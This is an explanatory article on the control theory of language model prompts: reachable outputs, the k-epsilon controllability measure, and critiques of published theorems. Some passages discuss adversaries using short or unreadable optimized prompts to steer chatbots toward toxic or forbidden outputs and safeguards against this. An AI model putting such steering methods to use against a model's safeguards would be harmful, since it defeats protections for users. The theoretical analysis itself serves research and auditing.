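# Reachability and controllability of language model outputs

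## A prompt as the input to a controlled system

Reachability and controllability are concepts from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how inputs steer a machine or process towards a desired condition. For a large language model, they concern which outputs some prompt can produce, how long that prompt has to be, and which outputs no prompt can produce. A developer who builds software on a language model wants some prompt to produce the intended output, while an auditor wants to know that no prompt produces a forbidden one, which is much harder to establish.

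Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) believed that *Taming AI Bots* was the first paper to formally define the controllability of language models. Later that year, *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defined a language model as a control system. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, restates that definition almost unchanged.

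### Tokens and decoding

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Bhargava and colleagues put the vocabulary at 30,000 tokens for Llama and 65,536 for Falcon, the two families of open models in their experiments. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

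$$P(y) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of token $y$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the model. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, a, b and c, with scores 0, 2 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 9%, 67% and 24%. The probability of b rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51% at temperature 2.

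The model outputs only these probabilities. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and it approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards zero.

In theory, greedy decoding always yields the same output for the same prompt, but the outputs of commercial services often vary. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines that attributes most of this variation to server load. As load changes, so does the number of requests that a server processes together, which slightly changes the results of the arithmetic. Engineers can remove the variation, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*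 (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for running language models. That mode also accepts a random seed with each request, which makes even sampled text repeatable.

### The language model as a system

Control theory describes a system by its state, its input, a transition rule and a readout. In a heated room the state is the temperature, the input is the power of the heater, the transition rule is the physics that gives the next temperature from the present one and the heating, and the readout is the number on the thermometer. Bhargava and colleagues fill in the same parts for a language model, with time running in whole steps, one token per step:

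- The state is the entire token sequence so far. The state space is therefore the set of all finite token sequences, written $\mathcal{V}^*$, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary.
- The input at each step is either one token from the vocabulary or nothing, written $\emptyset$.
- The transition rule appends the input token to the state if there is one. If the input is $\emptyset$, the model generates a token and the rule appends that.
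- The readout returns the most recent $r$ tokens of the state. (Taken literally, the indices in the paper's formula pick out $r+1$ tokens, but the accompanying text asks for $r$.)

This system differs from the heated room in that its state is discrete and grows with every step, whereas the room's temperature remains a single number. The heater and the weather also act on the room at the same time, while each new token comes from either the controller or the model. Once the controller has finished, it can influence the output only through the text it has already supplied.

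The controller usually chooses only part of the context. A company that runs a chatbot writes the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation, but does not choose what users type or what a web search returns. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, a blog post that accompanies the Magic Word paper, describes this as the ordinary situation in software. The formal treatment therefore splits the context into an imposed state $x_0$, which the controller cannot change, and a control input $u$ of $k$ tokens, which it chooses freely. Who counts as the controller depends on the question. If the question is whether a user can get round the company's instructions, the user is the controller and the system prompt is the imposed state.

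The control tokens can go before or after $x_0$. Strictly, a rule that only appends puts them after it. Bhargava and colleagues call the order a design decision and concentrate on control tokens placed before $x_0$, as when a developer writes a prompt to precede text that comes later.

Other papers define the parts differently, so their results concern different kinds of control. Soatto and colleagues keep only a window of the most recent tokens, so old text drops out of the state, and they have the user and model take turns. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) replaces the token sequence with a vector from inside the model, and its input is a second vector added to the first. Such a controller needs access to the model's internals, so results about it do not apply to prompts. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, count time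 in turns of a dialogue, and their readout can be any measured property of a reply, such as its length or formality. Their user may react to each reply, which makes the control closed-loop. Nosrati and colleagues class the single prompt as open-loop because the controller fixes every token of it before the model answers.

The strength of a claim depends heavily on the choice of readout. A model might produce replies of every length from one to ten words and still be unable to produce most ten-word sentences.

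### Reachable outputs and controllability

An output $y$ is reachable from an imposed state $x_0$ if at least one allowed control input leads the model from $x_0$ to $y$. The reachable output set, $R_y(x_0)$, contains all such outputs. The set $R_y^k(x_0)$ contains only the outputs reachable with control inputs of at most $k$ tokens.

Since the controller may write any token into the state, it could write $y$ at the end and let the readout return it. Every output would then be reachable from every imposed state, regardless of the model. Bhargava and colleagues exclude this case by reading the output when the context holds the $k$ control tokens, the imposed state and exactly $r$ further tokens generated by the model. A prompt may still quote the target and ask the model to repeat it, because the model then generates the output itself.

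A system is output controllable if its reachable output set is all of $\mathcal{V}^*$ from every imposed state. This condition is strict because it covers outputs of every length, including random strings, and every imposed state, even a long text that strongly favors a different output. Nobody can check it by experiment, so Bhargava and colleagues measure a weaker property, k-epsilon controllability, which allows a small share of the targets in a given dataset to be unreachable.

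### A model with three tokens

A toy model illustrates the definitions. Its vocabulary is {a, b, c}, the imposed state is the single token "a", and control tokens go in front of it. Decoding is greedy, and the output is the next token. With no prompt, the output is b. The prefix "b" makes the context "b a", and the output becomes c. The prefix "b c" makes the context "b c a", and the output becomes a. With either of the other one-token prefixes, "a" or "c", the output is still b.

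| Control tokens allowed (k) | Possible prompts | Reachable next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | {b} |
| at most 1 | 4 | {b, c} |
| at most 2 | 13 | {a, b, c} |

The prompt counts include the empty prompt. Allowing one token adds three prompts, and allowing two tokens adds nine more. The other eight two-token prefixes cannot change the last row because the set already contains the whole vocabulary.

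The sets never shrink as $k$ increases, because "at most two tokens" still allows one or none. If the controller had to use exactly two tokens, b might no longer be reachable, but we can't tell from the description of the model. The shortest prompt that reaches each target has zero tokens for b, one for c and two for a.

The same loophole exists here. A controller with one token could write "a" after the imposed "a" and point to the last token of the context, but the model would have generated nothing. The token "a" is unreachable at $k = 1$.

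With a coarser readout that records only whether the next token is b, a single control token is enough to produce either answer, although one of the three tokens is still unreachable. Even the toy model's success at $k = 2$ does not establish output controllability, which would require the same success from "b", "c a b" and every other imposed state, for outputs of any length.

### Why sampling needs a threshold

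With sampling instead of greedy decoding, the first row of the table changes completely. An exponential is always positive, so softmax gives every token a positive probability at any temperature above zero. The probability of a longer output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Soatto and colleagues state this for "sufficiently high" temperatures, but by the formula it holds at any positive temperature. If "reachable" only means "possible", every finite output is reachable from every imposed state without a prompt, and an untrained network with random weights is as controllable as the best trained model.

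Some decoding rules, such as top-p sampling, discard the least probable tokens before drawing one, which sets the discarded tokens' probability to exactly zero. Under plain sampling, though, knowing that an output is possible is almost no help in predicting whether anyone will see it. A run of ten tokens that each have a probability of 9% comes up about 3.5 times in 100 billion attempts.

To fix this, we can count an output as reachable only if some prompt gives it a probability of at least a threshold $\theta$. In the earlier example with scores 2, 1 and 0, at temperature 1 and with no prompt, a threshold of 0.05 admits all three tokens, 0.2 admits b and c, and 0.5 admits only b. Since probabilities sum to one, at most $1/\theta$ outputs of a given length can meet the threshold under a single prompt, so with a high threshold the controller again needs different prompts for different outputs.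 The reachable set now depends on $\theta$ as well as on the model, so a claim of controllability means little without a stated threshold. Soatto and colleagues use a threshold close to 1 for controllability. Cheng and colleagues apply theirs to a probability that depends on how the experimenter draws the prompts.

### Inner estimates and outer bounds

Anyone can try all 13 prompts on the toy model. Falcon's vocabulary allows $65{,}536^{10}$ ten-token prompts, about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, which is too many to try, so for real models researchers bound the reachable set from above and below.

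A search estimates the reachable set from the inside. An algorithm proposes prompts, runs the model on them, and lists every output. This list is an inner estimate. Every output on it is certainly reachable, but an output may be missing only because the search was too weak. For example, a search on the toy model that tried only the three one-token prefixes and "a a" would miss the prompt that yields a. For the same reason, the true share of reachable targets may be higher than the share an experiment reports.

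An outer bound is a set that provably contains every reachable output, so no allowed prompt, including one nobody has thought of, can produce an output outside it. The bound may be much larger than the set of reachable outputs, so an output inside it may not be reachable.

*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) examines whether some tokens can never be the most probable next token. In a model's last layer, a token's score is the dot product of its weight vector and a feature vector that summarizes the context, plus a constant in some models. If there is no constant and one token's weight vector is a weighted average of other tokens' weight vectors, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so another token scores at least as high whatever the prompt.

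Their procedure first searches for a feature vector that gives the token the highest probability. If the search fails, an exact method either finds such a vector or proves that none exists. They found no tokens without such a vector in 7 language models and some in 13 of 143 translation models, mostly rare and noisy vocabulary entries. If no such vector exists, no prompt can make the model output the token under greedy decoding. Finding one shows only that the last layer doesn't prevent the token from being chosen, since there may be no prompt that produces that vector.

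Work on prompts as control inputs has the same gap. Bhargava and colleagues give inner estimates for whole models, but their outer bound covers only a single layer of self-attention, the component in which the tokens of a context exchange information. The estimates and the bound therefore do not apply to the same set, and much of the disagreement over which outputs prompts can reach concerns the gap between them.

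Soatto and colleagues argue from theory that a well-trained model is controllable within the space of meanings, which means that a suitable prompt can steer it to any meaningful output. Bhargava and colleagues rely mainly on a search for prompts, and find that ten or fewer control tokens can turn most of the plausible next tokens they tested into the model's first choice. Cheng and colleagues find that prompting gives partial and unreliable control, with results that vary by model, task and starting text even for simple requests.

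## The view that prompts can steer a model to any meaningful output

In early 2023, users steered a popular chatbot into saying things that ordinary readers found spooky or outrageous, and its provider restricted access. Soatto and colleagues open their paper with this episode and ask whether someone who chooses the prompts freely can bring a chatbot into any state. They conclude that this is possible if the target is something a person might have written.

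The restriction to meaningful outputs excludes very little that anyone would want. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens allow $10^{4000}$ sequences, almost all of them gibberish, while the authors estimate that the internet contains around $10^{10}$ tokens of text.

### Meanings and meaningful sentences

Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a set of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent. "The shop is shut" and "The store has closed" might belong to one such set. They reason that no single sentence is the official expression of a meaning, so only a relation between sentences can define it. The classifier has to come from outside the text, in practice from people who label or rank sentences.

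The strength of the claim that a model can reach "any meaning" depends on how finely the classifier distinguishes meanings. If the classifier only separates toxic sentences from all others, there are two meanings, and a model that can produce one sentence of each kind reaches both.

The set of meaningful sentences, $\sigma(\mathcal{I})$, contains the sentence segments found on the internet, $\mathcal{I}$, and anything formed by joining, cutting and completing them. Meaningful sentences need not be true or sensible. The definition sets no minimum length for a segment but excludes single tokens, since otherwise every sequence would count as meaningful.

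### Reaching a sentence almost surely

With sampling, a model can in principle generate any sentence, so Soatto and colleagues add a threshold. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of complete sentences that the model can generate, the $\theta$-reachable set is

$$\mathcal{R}_\theta = \{x \in \mathcal{R} : P(x) \geq \theta\}$$

They call a model well-trained if $\mathcal{R}_\theta \subseteq \sigma(\mathcal{I})$ for some $\theta > 0$, which means that every sufficiently likely sentence is meaningful. In prose, they also require the model to generate all meaningful sentences with high probability, but the formula doesn't include this requirement. A model that answers "Hello." to everything satisfies the formula. So does an untrained network, because the $\theta$-reachable set is empty when $\theta$ is above the probability of the network's most likely sentence. The later steps of the argument depend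 on the stronger requirement.

On this view, a model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model generate it with probability close to 1. In the simplest version, the controller picks a single starting token. If the required probability $\theta$ is above one half, each starting token can lead to at most one sentence, so a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could reach at most 50,000 sentences. The paper treats this version briefly, then covers controllers that write part of a sentence or take turns in a conversation.

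A meaning is easier for the controller to reach than an exact wording. Suppose that after some prompt a model generates three paraphrases with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 25%. None of them passes a threshold of 90%, but their shared meaning has a probability of 95%. The view is most persuasive for targets of this kind, because the controller may use any prompt and needs only one of many wordings, and because the model was trained to continue human text, where most sentences have some context that leads up to them.

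### A conversation as a control system

For conversations, Soatto and colleagues keep a window of the $C$ most recent tokens, $x_1$ to $x_C$. In each round the model adds one token, the user adds one token, and the two oldest tokens drop out:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i+2}(t), \quad i = 1, \dots, C-2$$

$$x_{C-1}(t+1) = f(x(t)), \qquad x_C(t+1) = u(t)$$

Here $t$ counts rounds, $f$ gives the model's next token and $u$ is the user's token. (The paper prints $x_{i+1}$ in the first equation, but its proofs use $x_{i+2}$.) The theorems don't account for sampling, so $f(x)$ is a single token determined by $x$.

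The last $\ell$ tokens are controllable if, from every window and for every target of $\ell$ tokens, some finite sequence of user tokens makes the window end in the target. This setup favors the user more than an ordinary chat does, because the user may interject after every token of the model's reply and writes about half of the target's tokens. Bhargava and colleagues later excluded user-written tokens from the output.

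### Theorem 1: what control requires

Theorem 1 gives a necessary condition for the last $\ell$ tokens to be controllable. For every choice of the last $\ell-2$ tokens in the window and every token $y$, some choice of the first $C-\ell+2$ tokens must make the model output $y$. In other words, the next-token map must be surjective as a function of those first tokens.

The proof works backward one round from the target. Suppose the window holds four tokens and the target is "a b c d", where the model generated c and the user then wrote d. One round earlier, the window was "? ? a b", and the model generated c from it. The two unknown tokens have since dropped out of the window, so they can be anything. If no choice of them makes the model generate c, the target is unreachable. Since a, b and c are arbitrary, every target is reachable only if the model can generate any token after any pair, given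 some choice of the two tokens before that pair.

The condition seems easy to meet for a short target in a long window, because thousands of earlier tokens can be chosen freely. But it fails if there is even one token that the model never outputs. Grivas and colleagues found no token that the last layer rules out in the language models they checked. Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts that produce tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and found none for some of those tokens, although a failed search doesn't prove that a token is unreachable.

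### Theorem 2: what is supposed to suffice

Theorem 2 concerns the user token in slot $C-\ell+2$ of the window if $\ell$ is even, or slot $C-\ell+1$ if $\ell$ is odd. According to the theorem, the last $\ell$ tokens are controllable if, whenever all the other tokens are held fixed, the map from this token to the model's next token is a bijection, meaning that each choice gives a different output and every output occurs.

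For $\ell = 2$, the slot is the last one. To prove this case, suppose the target is "c d". The user finds and writes the token that makes the model answer c, waits for the answer, and then writes d. By repeatedly choosing tokens this way to get the answers they want, the user could dictate every word of the model's side of the conversation.

For longer targets the slot lies further back, so the user's token takes effect there only after a delay. Soatto and colleagues use feedback linearization, a method from nonlinear control, to describe the window in terms of the model's future outputs. They argue that the user can set each of these outputs with a token chosen in advance.

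This step has a gap. The user's token also changes the reply in between, which then feeds into the later reply, and the two effects can cancel. A small model shows that they sometimes do. Let the vocabulary be {0, 1} and the window four tokens long. The second token is the user's previous one, the third is the model's reply to it, and the fourth is the user's latest. The model follows this rule:

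- If its last reply matched the user's previous token, it copies the user's latest token.
- If its last reply was the opposite, it outputs the opposite of the user's latest token.

Changing the second token always changes the output, so the bijection condition for $\ell = 4$ holds. But once the model copies a user token, it copies every later one. From the window "0 0 0 0", no sequence of user tokens leads to "0 0 1 0", in which the model outputs a 1 after the user's 0. Theorem 2 is therefore false as stated. The same rule is also a counterexample for longer windows, including the six-token window in the paper's proof. The case $\ell = 2$ is unaffected.

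Even there, real models don't meet the condition. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 possible tokens in the slot would have to produce 50,000 different next tokens, whatever the user and the model had put in the rest of the window. The condition fails if any two of them lead to the same greedy output, as in the previous section's three-token model, where the prefixes "a" and "c" both left the output at b. A useful chatbot has to fail it, since it should still answer "Paris" when a question about the capital of France contains a typo. Such a chatbot may still be controllable, because the condition was only meant to be sufficient and a user has many other slots to work with.

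Soatto and colleagues also require a chatbot to be "attentive", meaning that its output responds to every token in the prompt. This requirement concerns continuous quantities such as scores, and a small change in the scores usually doesn't change which token is most probable.

The map from prompts to the vectors inside the model isn't a bijection either. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) restates a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that, with random initial weights and suitably smooth activation functions, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states, and that a finite amount of training preserves this. The map is therefore injective, but it isn't surjective, because prompts form a countable set and most vectors correspond to no prompt.

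Mishra and colleagues use this to show that adding a steering vector to the model's activations almost surely produces a state that no prompt can reproduce exactly. They therefore warn against inferring that a model is vulnerable to prompts because it is vulnerable to steering. Their theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the same output, because greedy decoding assigns the same token to a whole region of vectors, and a prompt only has to produce a vector in that region.

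### A postulate in place of a proof

Soatto and colleagues use their Postulate 1 to move from tokens to meanings. They postulate that the map from input sentences to output sentences is surjective but not injective, so every output has at least one input and some have several. They also postulate that all the inputs that lead to a given output mean the same thing, which makes the map effectively a bijection between meanings.

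The part of this view about sentences faces a counting problem. There are finitely many windows of $C$ tokens, and a surjective map from a finite set to itself must also be injective. So under greedy decoding, if two windows lead to the same result, no window leads to some other result. Sampling avoids this only at low probability thresholds, because once $\theta$ exceeds one half, each input can again account for at most one output.

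The claim about meanings conflicts with ordinary usage. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the Louvre in?" can both produce the answer "Paris", but they are different questions. Defining a text's meaning by its possible continuations avoids this conflict. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) offers such a definition, in which two texts share a meaning if the model assigns the same probabilities to every possible continuation. Injectivity then holds more or less by definition. Surjectivity, which is what matters for reachability, still has no proof.

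Liu and colleagues also give a stricter definition, under which two texts share a meaning if they put the model into exactly the same internal state. The theorem that Mishra and colleagues restate implies that almost every text that fits in the context window would then have its own meaning, so steering a model to a meaning would be no easier than steering it to an exact sentence.

Soatto and colleagues call their postulate of surjectivity "the most fragile element of our analysis" and describe the paper as a provisional first attempt. They postulate surjectivity because testing it would require searching exponentially many prompts, which they consider possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

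They also restrict the inputs to meaningful sentences, arguing that gibberish falls outside the data a model learned from, so nobody can predict what the model will produce. This excludes the unreadable strings that search algorithms often find, including many of the prompts an adversary might use. They do warn that arbitrary inputs could in theory let an adversary extract the model's weights, and they recommend safeguards on input as well as output.

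Their experiments test whether a language model can itself serve as the classifier that defines meanings, not whether a prompt exists for every meaning. On six datasets, the models had to pick which of two replies people preferred. LLaMA-7B, which was not trained on human feedback, scored between 51.6% and 63.1%, while always giving the same answer would score between 50.3% and 57.3%. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 reached 75.0% on a dataset about helpfulness, almost matching the 75.5% of a model trained for the task, but only 51.1% on a dataset of simple explanations, below the 53.8% from always giving the same answer. The scores also varied widely with the examples in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues measured control directly and found the models they tested "seldom controllable on simple tasks".

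### Surjectivity when the controller chooses vectors

A proof of surjectivity does exist for a more powerful controller. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, let the controller feed arbitrary vectors into the model in place of tokens. In a GPT-style transformer each layer adds a correction to its input, and normalization keeps the size of the correction below a fixed limit. To produce a target vector $y$, the controller needs an input $x$ with

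$$x = y - g(x)$$

where $g$ is the correction. Since $g$ is bounded, the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an $x$ exists. The argument needs almost nothing from the weights except that $g$ is continuous, so safety training can't remove the property.

A test on GPT-2 used 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles and 25 strings of random words, up to 50 words long, as target outputs. An optimization algorithm found input vectors that produced all 45. However, the algorithm chose a separate vector for each position and took one output word from each, whereas in normal use the model generates each word from the prompt and its own earlier output.

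Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems don't directly cover prompts made of tokens. They also prove a negative result for generation. If the model's first output vector becomes its next input, the second output vector must lie within a fixed distance of the first, so many pairs of vectors are impossible. Like Mishra and colleagues' result, this one concerns exact vectors, so every pair of tokens might still be reachable.

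### Prompts as programs

Other theorems concern which functions a prompt can make a model compute. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The transformer executes the program one instruction at a time and records each step as text. A computation that takes $t$ steps on a standard Turing machine takes the transformer on the order of $t \log t$ steps.

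This implies that every bit string is reachable from every imposed state, where the imposed state, in the previous section's terms, is the input. For any bit string, the function that ignores its input and prints that string is computable, so some prompt makes the transformer print the string whatever input follows.

But Qiu and colleagues chose this transformer's weights so that it executes programs, and they assumed exact arithmetic and a form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions. The proof shows that the transformer design allows such a model, but it doesn't show whether training on internet text produces anything like it.

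Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, come closer to an answer because they use a trained model. They show that a system of 2,027 text-rewriting rules can simulate a universal Turing machine, and they conclude that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro can apply these rules when given a suitable prompt. They used greedy decoding, with an extension that lets the model process inputs longer than its context window. This is evidence that a trained model can follow a very general program. But the researchers wrote the prompt themselves, so the result is little evidence of whether a controller could steer a model against someone else's instructions, or make it produce a particular English sentence rather than a coded string.

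The remaining theorems give the controller vectors again, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the weights:

- The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a result on frozen models with vectors placed in front of the input. Suitably chosen vectors let such a model approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. The survey lists the effectiveness of prompting for discrete functions as an open question.
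- *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) obtains short prompts for approximating continuous functions, but only for a specially constructed eight-layer transformer with an unusual activation function in its first layer.
- Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions if the controller supplies suitable vectors. The vectors make the layer imitate a classical method of statistical smoothing.

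Hsu and Lai's result shows that we can learn little about trained models from such theorems. If a random network passes the test, passing it can't show what training has achieved. Most of the control comes from the vectors, which a user can't supply by typing text.

### Safeguards as obstacle avoidance

If prompts can steer a model to any meaningful output, both an adversary and the company that runs the model can use them. Soatto and colleagues treat toxic sentences as an obstacle, like a wall in a robot's path. An adversary tries to steer the conversation to them in as few turns as possible, and the designer tries to delay this as long as possible.

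They argue that a chatbot trained only on harmless text can be steered into toxic output at least as early as one trained on all kinds of text, because it detects toxic states less reliably. They conclude that a chatbot's training should include as much toxic text as possible. A filter that blocks toxic messages also helps, but it may act too late.

Their main proposal is an extra input $v$, which the designer controls:

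$$x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), v(t)) + n(t)$$

where $F$ is the update of the whole window and $n$ is the randomness from sampling. A standing instruction such as "be nice" is a simple example of $v$. A more ambitious system would simulate several continuations of each unfinished sentence, estimate how often they end in toxic text and intervene early, much as a robot turns before it reaches the wall.

Because the interventions also affect ordinary users, they should leave harmless conversations alone. The authors' suggested penalty for intervening doesn't ensure this, since it contains a factor that is zero whenever the conversation is harmless, so interference there isn't penalized. The authors also concede that the full optimization problem is probably intractable for current models, and they don't prove that any safeguard holds against a determined user. Nosrati and colleagues survey later attempts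 to keep models away from undesired meanings by modifying the prompt, the weights or the internal activations.

Soatto and colleagues also suggest that a model could score its own sentences during training, without a separate model of human preferences, but they warn that such a loop might be unstable. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) later analyzed a related loop, in which models learn from their own output along with the original data. In the degenerate cases it describes, the model ends up producing only a few outputs, or its distribution becomes uniform over a large set. Either would be bad for control, and in the uniform case, each output's probability may be too low to pass any useful threshold.

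To choose the right token, the user has to know what is in the window. The controllability theorems leave out this requirement, which also helps the safeguards. Liu and colleagues show that if the state consists only of visible tokens, an observer can reconstruct its last $t$ tokens after $t$ steps and the whole window after $C$ steps. A hidden system prompt makes this impossible, because different internal states can produce the same visible text. The user then has to steer without knowing the state, which the provider can see in full.

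## The view that a few chosen tokens reach most outputs, and the k-epsilon measure

Soatto and colleagues allow only meaningful sentences as prompts and targets. Bhargava and colleagues let the controller use any sequence of tokens, readable or not, as a prompt or target, but they limit the prompt's length. They argue that a few well-chosen tokens are enough to produce most outputs. They base this mainly on experiments in which ten or fewer control tokens made the true next token of a Wikipedia passage the model's most likely prediction in over 97% of cases.

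Soatto and colleagues had already suggested limiting the controller, for instance to what a prompt engineer can do in a working day, because this shrinks the reachable set and makes steering a non-trivial problem. A token limit is easier to apply because tokens are easy to count.

*Toward a Control Theory of LLMs* gives a practical motive for the work. Benchmarks measure how well a model answers fixed questions, but a developer who can add $k$ tokens to the context wants to know whether any choice of them leads to the intended output, whatever else is in the context.

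### Why unreadable prompts count

A language model processes any sequence of tokens, including gibberish, so an analysis that leaves gibberish out makes the reachable set look smaller than it is. An auditor who claims that no ten-token prompt produces a certain output therefore has to cover unreadable prompts too. Unreadable prompts also matter to developers, because Bhargava and colleagues have in mind programs that construct prompts on the fly, and those prompts don't have to be readable by a person.

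Soatto and colleagues object to gibberish inputs because their effects are unpredictable. This is a good reason not to trust a theory about such inputs, but it is a weak objection to experiments, because anyone with access to the model can run a given string and see the result.

Allowing every token makes the result depend on who the controller is. In the experiments, many of the tokens in the optimized prompts came from a small part of the vocabulary, including reserved markers such as the one for unknown words. If a service strips these markers from users' messages, its users can't use many of the prompts, though its developers still can. A claim about $k$ control tokens should therefore state which tokens the controller may use.

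Bhargava and colleagues also argue that the probability a model gives to an output doesn't show whether a prompt can force it. Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after $x_0$. In a perfectly consistent model, this would be the average over all the texts that might have come before $x_0$, weighted by how common they are. Texts that raise the token's probability to one half or more could then make up at most 1 part in 5,000 of the total weight, since otherwise the average would exceed 1 in 10,000. That small share can still include a huge number of strings that people almost never write. These strings hardly affect the average, but the token is reachable if even one of them makes it the model's first choice. Real models are only roughly consistent in this way, but the same reasoning suggests why rare and unreadable prompts can force outputs that ordinary text can't.

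*Toward a Control Theory of LLMs* reports that short prompts could turn even the least likely tokens into the most likely ones. Likelihood still has some predictive value. In the first version of the paper, Bhargava and colleagues report a correlation of 0.69 to 0.71 between how improbable a target was without a prompt and how many control tokens it needed, which accounts for about half of the variation. The revised version calls the same quantity a poor predictor, but it also notes that the plots have no points where a target that was likely from the start needed a long prompt. A high initial probability is therefore good evidence that an output is easy to force, but a low one does not settle whether it is hard.

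### Why no real model is fully controllable

Engineers can determine whether a linear system is controllable with a single calculation, Kalman's rank condition. In a linear system, the next state is a matrix times the present state plus another matrix times the input. No comparable test is available for a language model, and no experiment can cover infinitely many targets and imposed states.

A stronger reason to give up the full definition is that no deterministic model with a finite context window can satisfy it. Only finitely many prompts fit in the window, and under greedy decoding each prompt leads to one output of any given length. The prompts therefore yield only finitely many outputs that fit in the window, while the definition requires every sequence in the infinite set $\mathcal{V}^*$ to be reachable.

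The limit takes effect quickly in the three-token model. If its window holds four tokens, the imposed "a" takes up one, leaving three for the prompt and output together.

- All three one-token outputs are reachable, as before.
- A two-token output leaves room for at most one control token. The four possible prompts can reach at most four of the nine two-token strings.
- A three-token output leaves no room for a prompt, so at most one of the 27 three-token strings is reachable.

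So the model can reach at most 8 of the 39 strings of one to three tokens, and none of the longer ones. It can't reach anything from an imposed state that fills the whole window.

Letting the window slide, so that old tokens drop out as new ones arrive, doesn't fix the definition. The model can then generate tokens indefinitely, but the $C$ tokens in its window determine everything it generates next. There are $|\mathcal{V}|^C$ possible windows and $|\mathcal{V}|^{C+1}$ strings of $C+1$ tokens, so at most one in $|\mathcal{V}|$ of those strings is reachable. The same bound holds for sampling if a string counts as reachable only when its probability exceeds a threshold above one half.

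Every real model fails the full definition, so we can't use that definition to tell a model that is easy to steer from one that hardly responds to prompts.

### The definition of k-epsilon controllability

The replacement concerns a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs $(x_0, y)$, each made up of an imposed state and a target output. A model is k-epsilon controllable on $\mathcal{D}$ if

$$\Pr_{(x_0, y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, y \notin R_y^k(x_0) \,\right] \leq \epsilon$$

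In words, for a pair $(x_0, y)$ drawn at random from the dataset, the probability that no prompt of $k$ or fewer tokens leads from $x_0$ to $y$ is at most $\epsilon$. Nosrati and colleagues adopt this definition in their survey.

Because the condition is an inequality, every model satisfies it for $\epsilon = 1$, and a model that satisfies it for 0.03 also satisfies it for 0.5. The informative number is the smallest $\epsilon$ that works, which is the share of unreachable pairs. Call it $\epsilon(k)$. For the toy model, with "a" as the imposed state and one pair for each of the targets b, c and a, it takes these values:

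| Control tokens allowed (k) | Unreachable targets | ε(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | c, a | 2/3 |
| at most 1 | a | 1/3 |
| at most 2 | none | 0 |

Epsilon cannot rise with $k$, since the reachable sets never shrink as $k$ grows. The drop in epsilon from $k-1$ to $k$ is the share of pairs whose shortest successful prompt has exactly $k$ tokens. If epsilon reaches zero, the sum of its values from $k = 0$ is the average length of the shortest successful prompt. In the toy model the sum is 2/3 + 1/3 + 0 = 1, which is the average of zero tokens for b, one for c and two for a.

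### What epsilon depends on

Epsilon depends heavily on the choice of targets. If the toy dataset contains only the target b, epsilon is 0 at every $k$. If it contains only a, epsilon is 1 until $k$ reaches 2. Falcon-7b's share of reachable targets fell from 97% to 46% when Bhargava and colleagues replaced the true next tokens with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A claim that a model has an epsilon of 3% is therefore incomplete unless it names the dataset.

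Epsilon is also an average, so it doesn't show whether any particular target can be reached. Even if epsilon is only 3%, the output a developer wants may be among the unreachable 3%, and even if epsilon is 90%, the forbidden output an auditor is concerned about may be among the 10% that can be reached.

If the dataset is a sample from a larger body of text, the measured epsilon has sampling error. With 500 independent pairs and an epsilon of 3%, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. Even if prompts reach all 500 targets, up to about 0.6% of the pairs in the larger body might be unreachable, at the 95% confidence level.

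The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, affects both the prompt budget and the targets. With the vocabulary sizes that Bhargava and colleagues give, Falcon has about 2,500 times as many possible ten-token prompts as Llama. A token that is a whole word for one model may be two pieces for the other, so "the next token" isn't the same target for both. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that this makes model families hard to compare. Measuring prompt length in characters or bits would remove part of the problem, but the targets would still differ.

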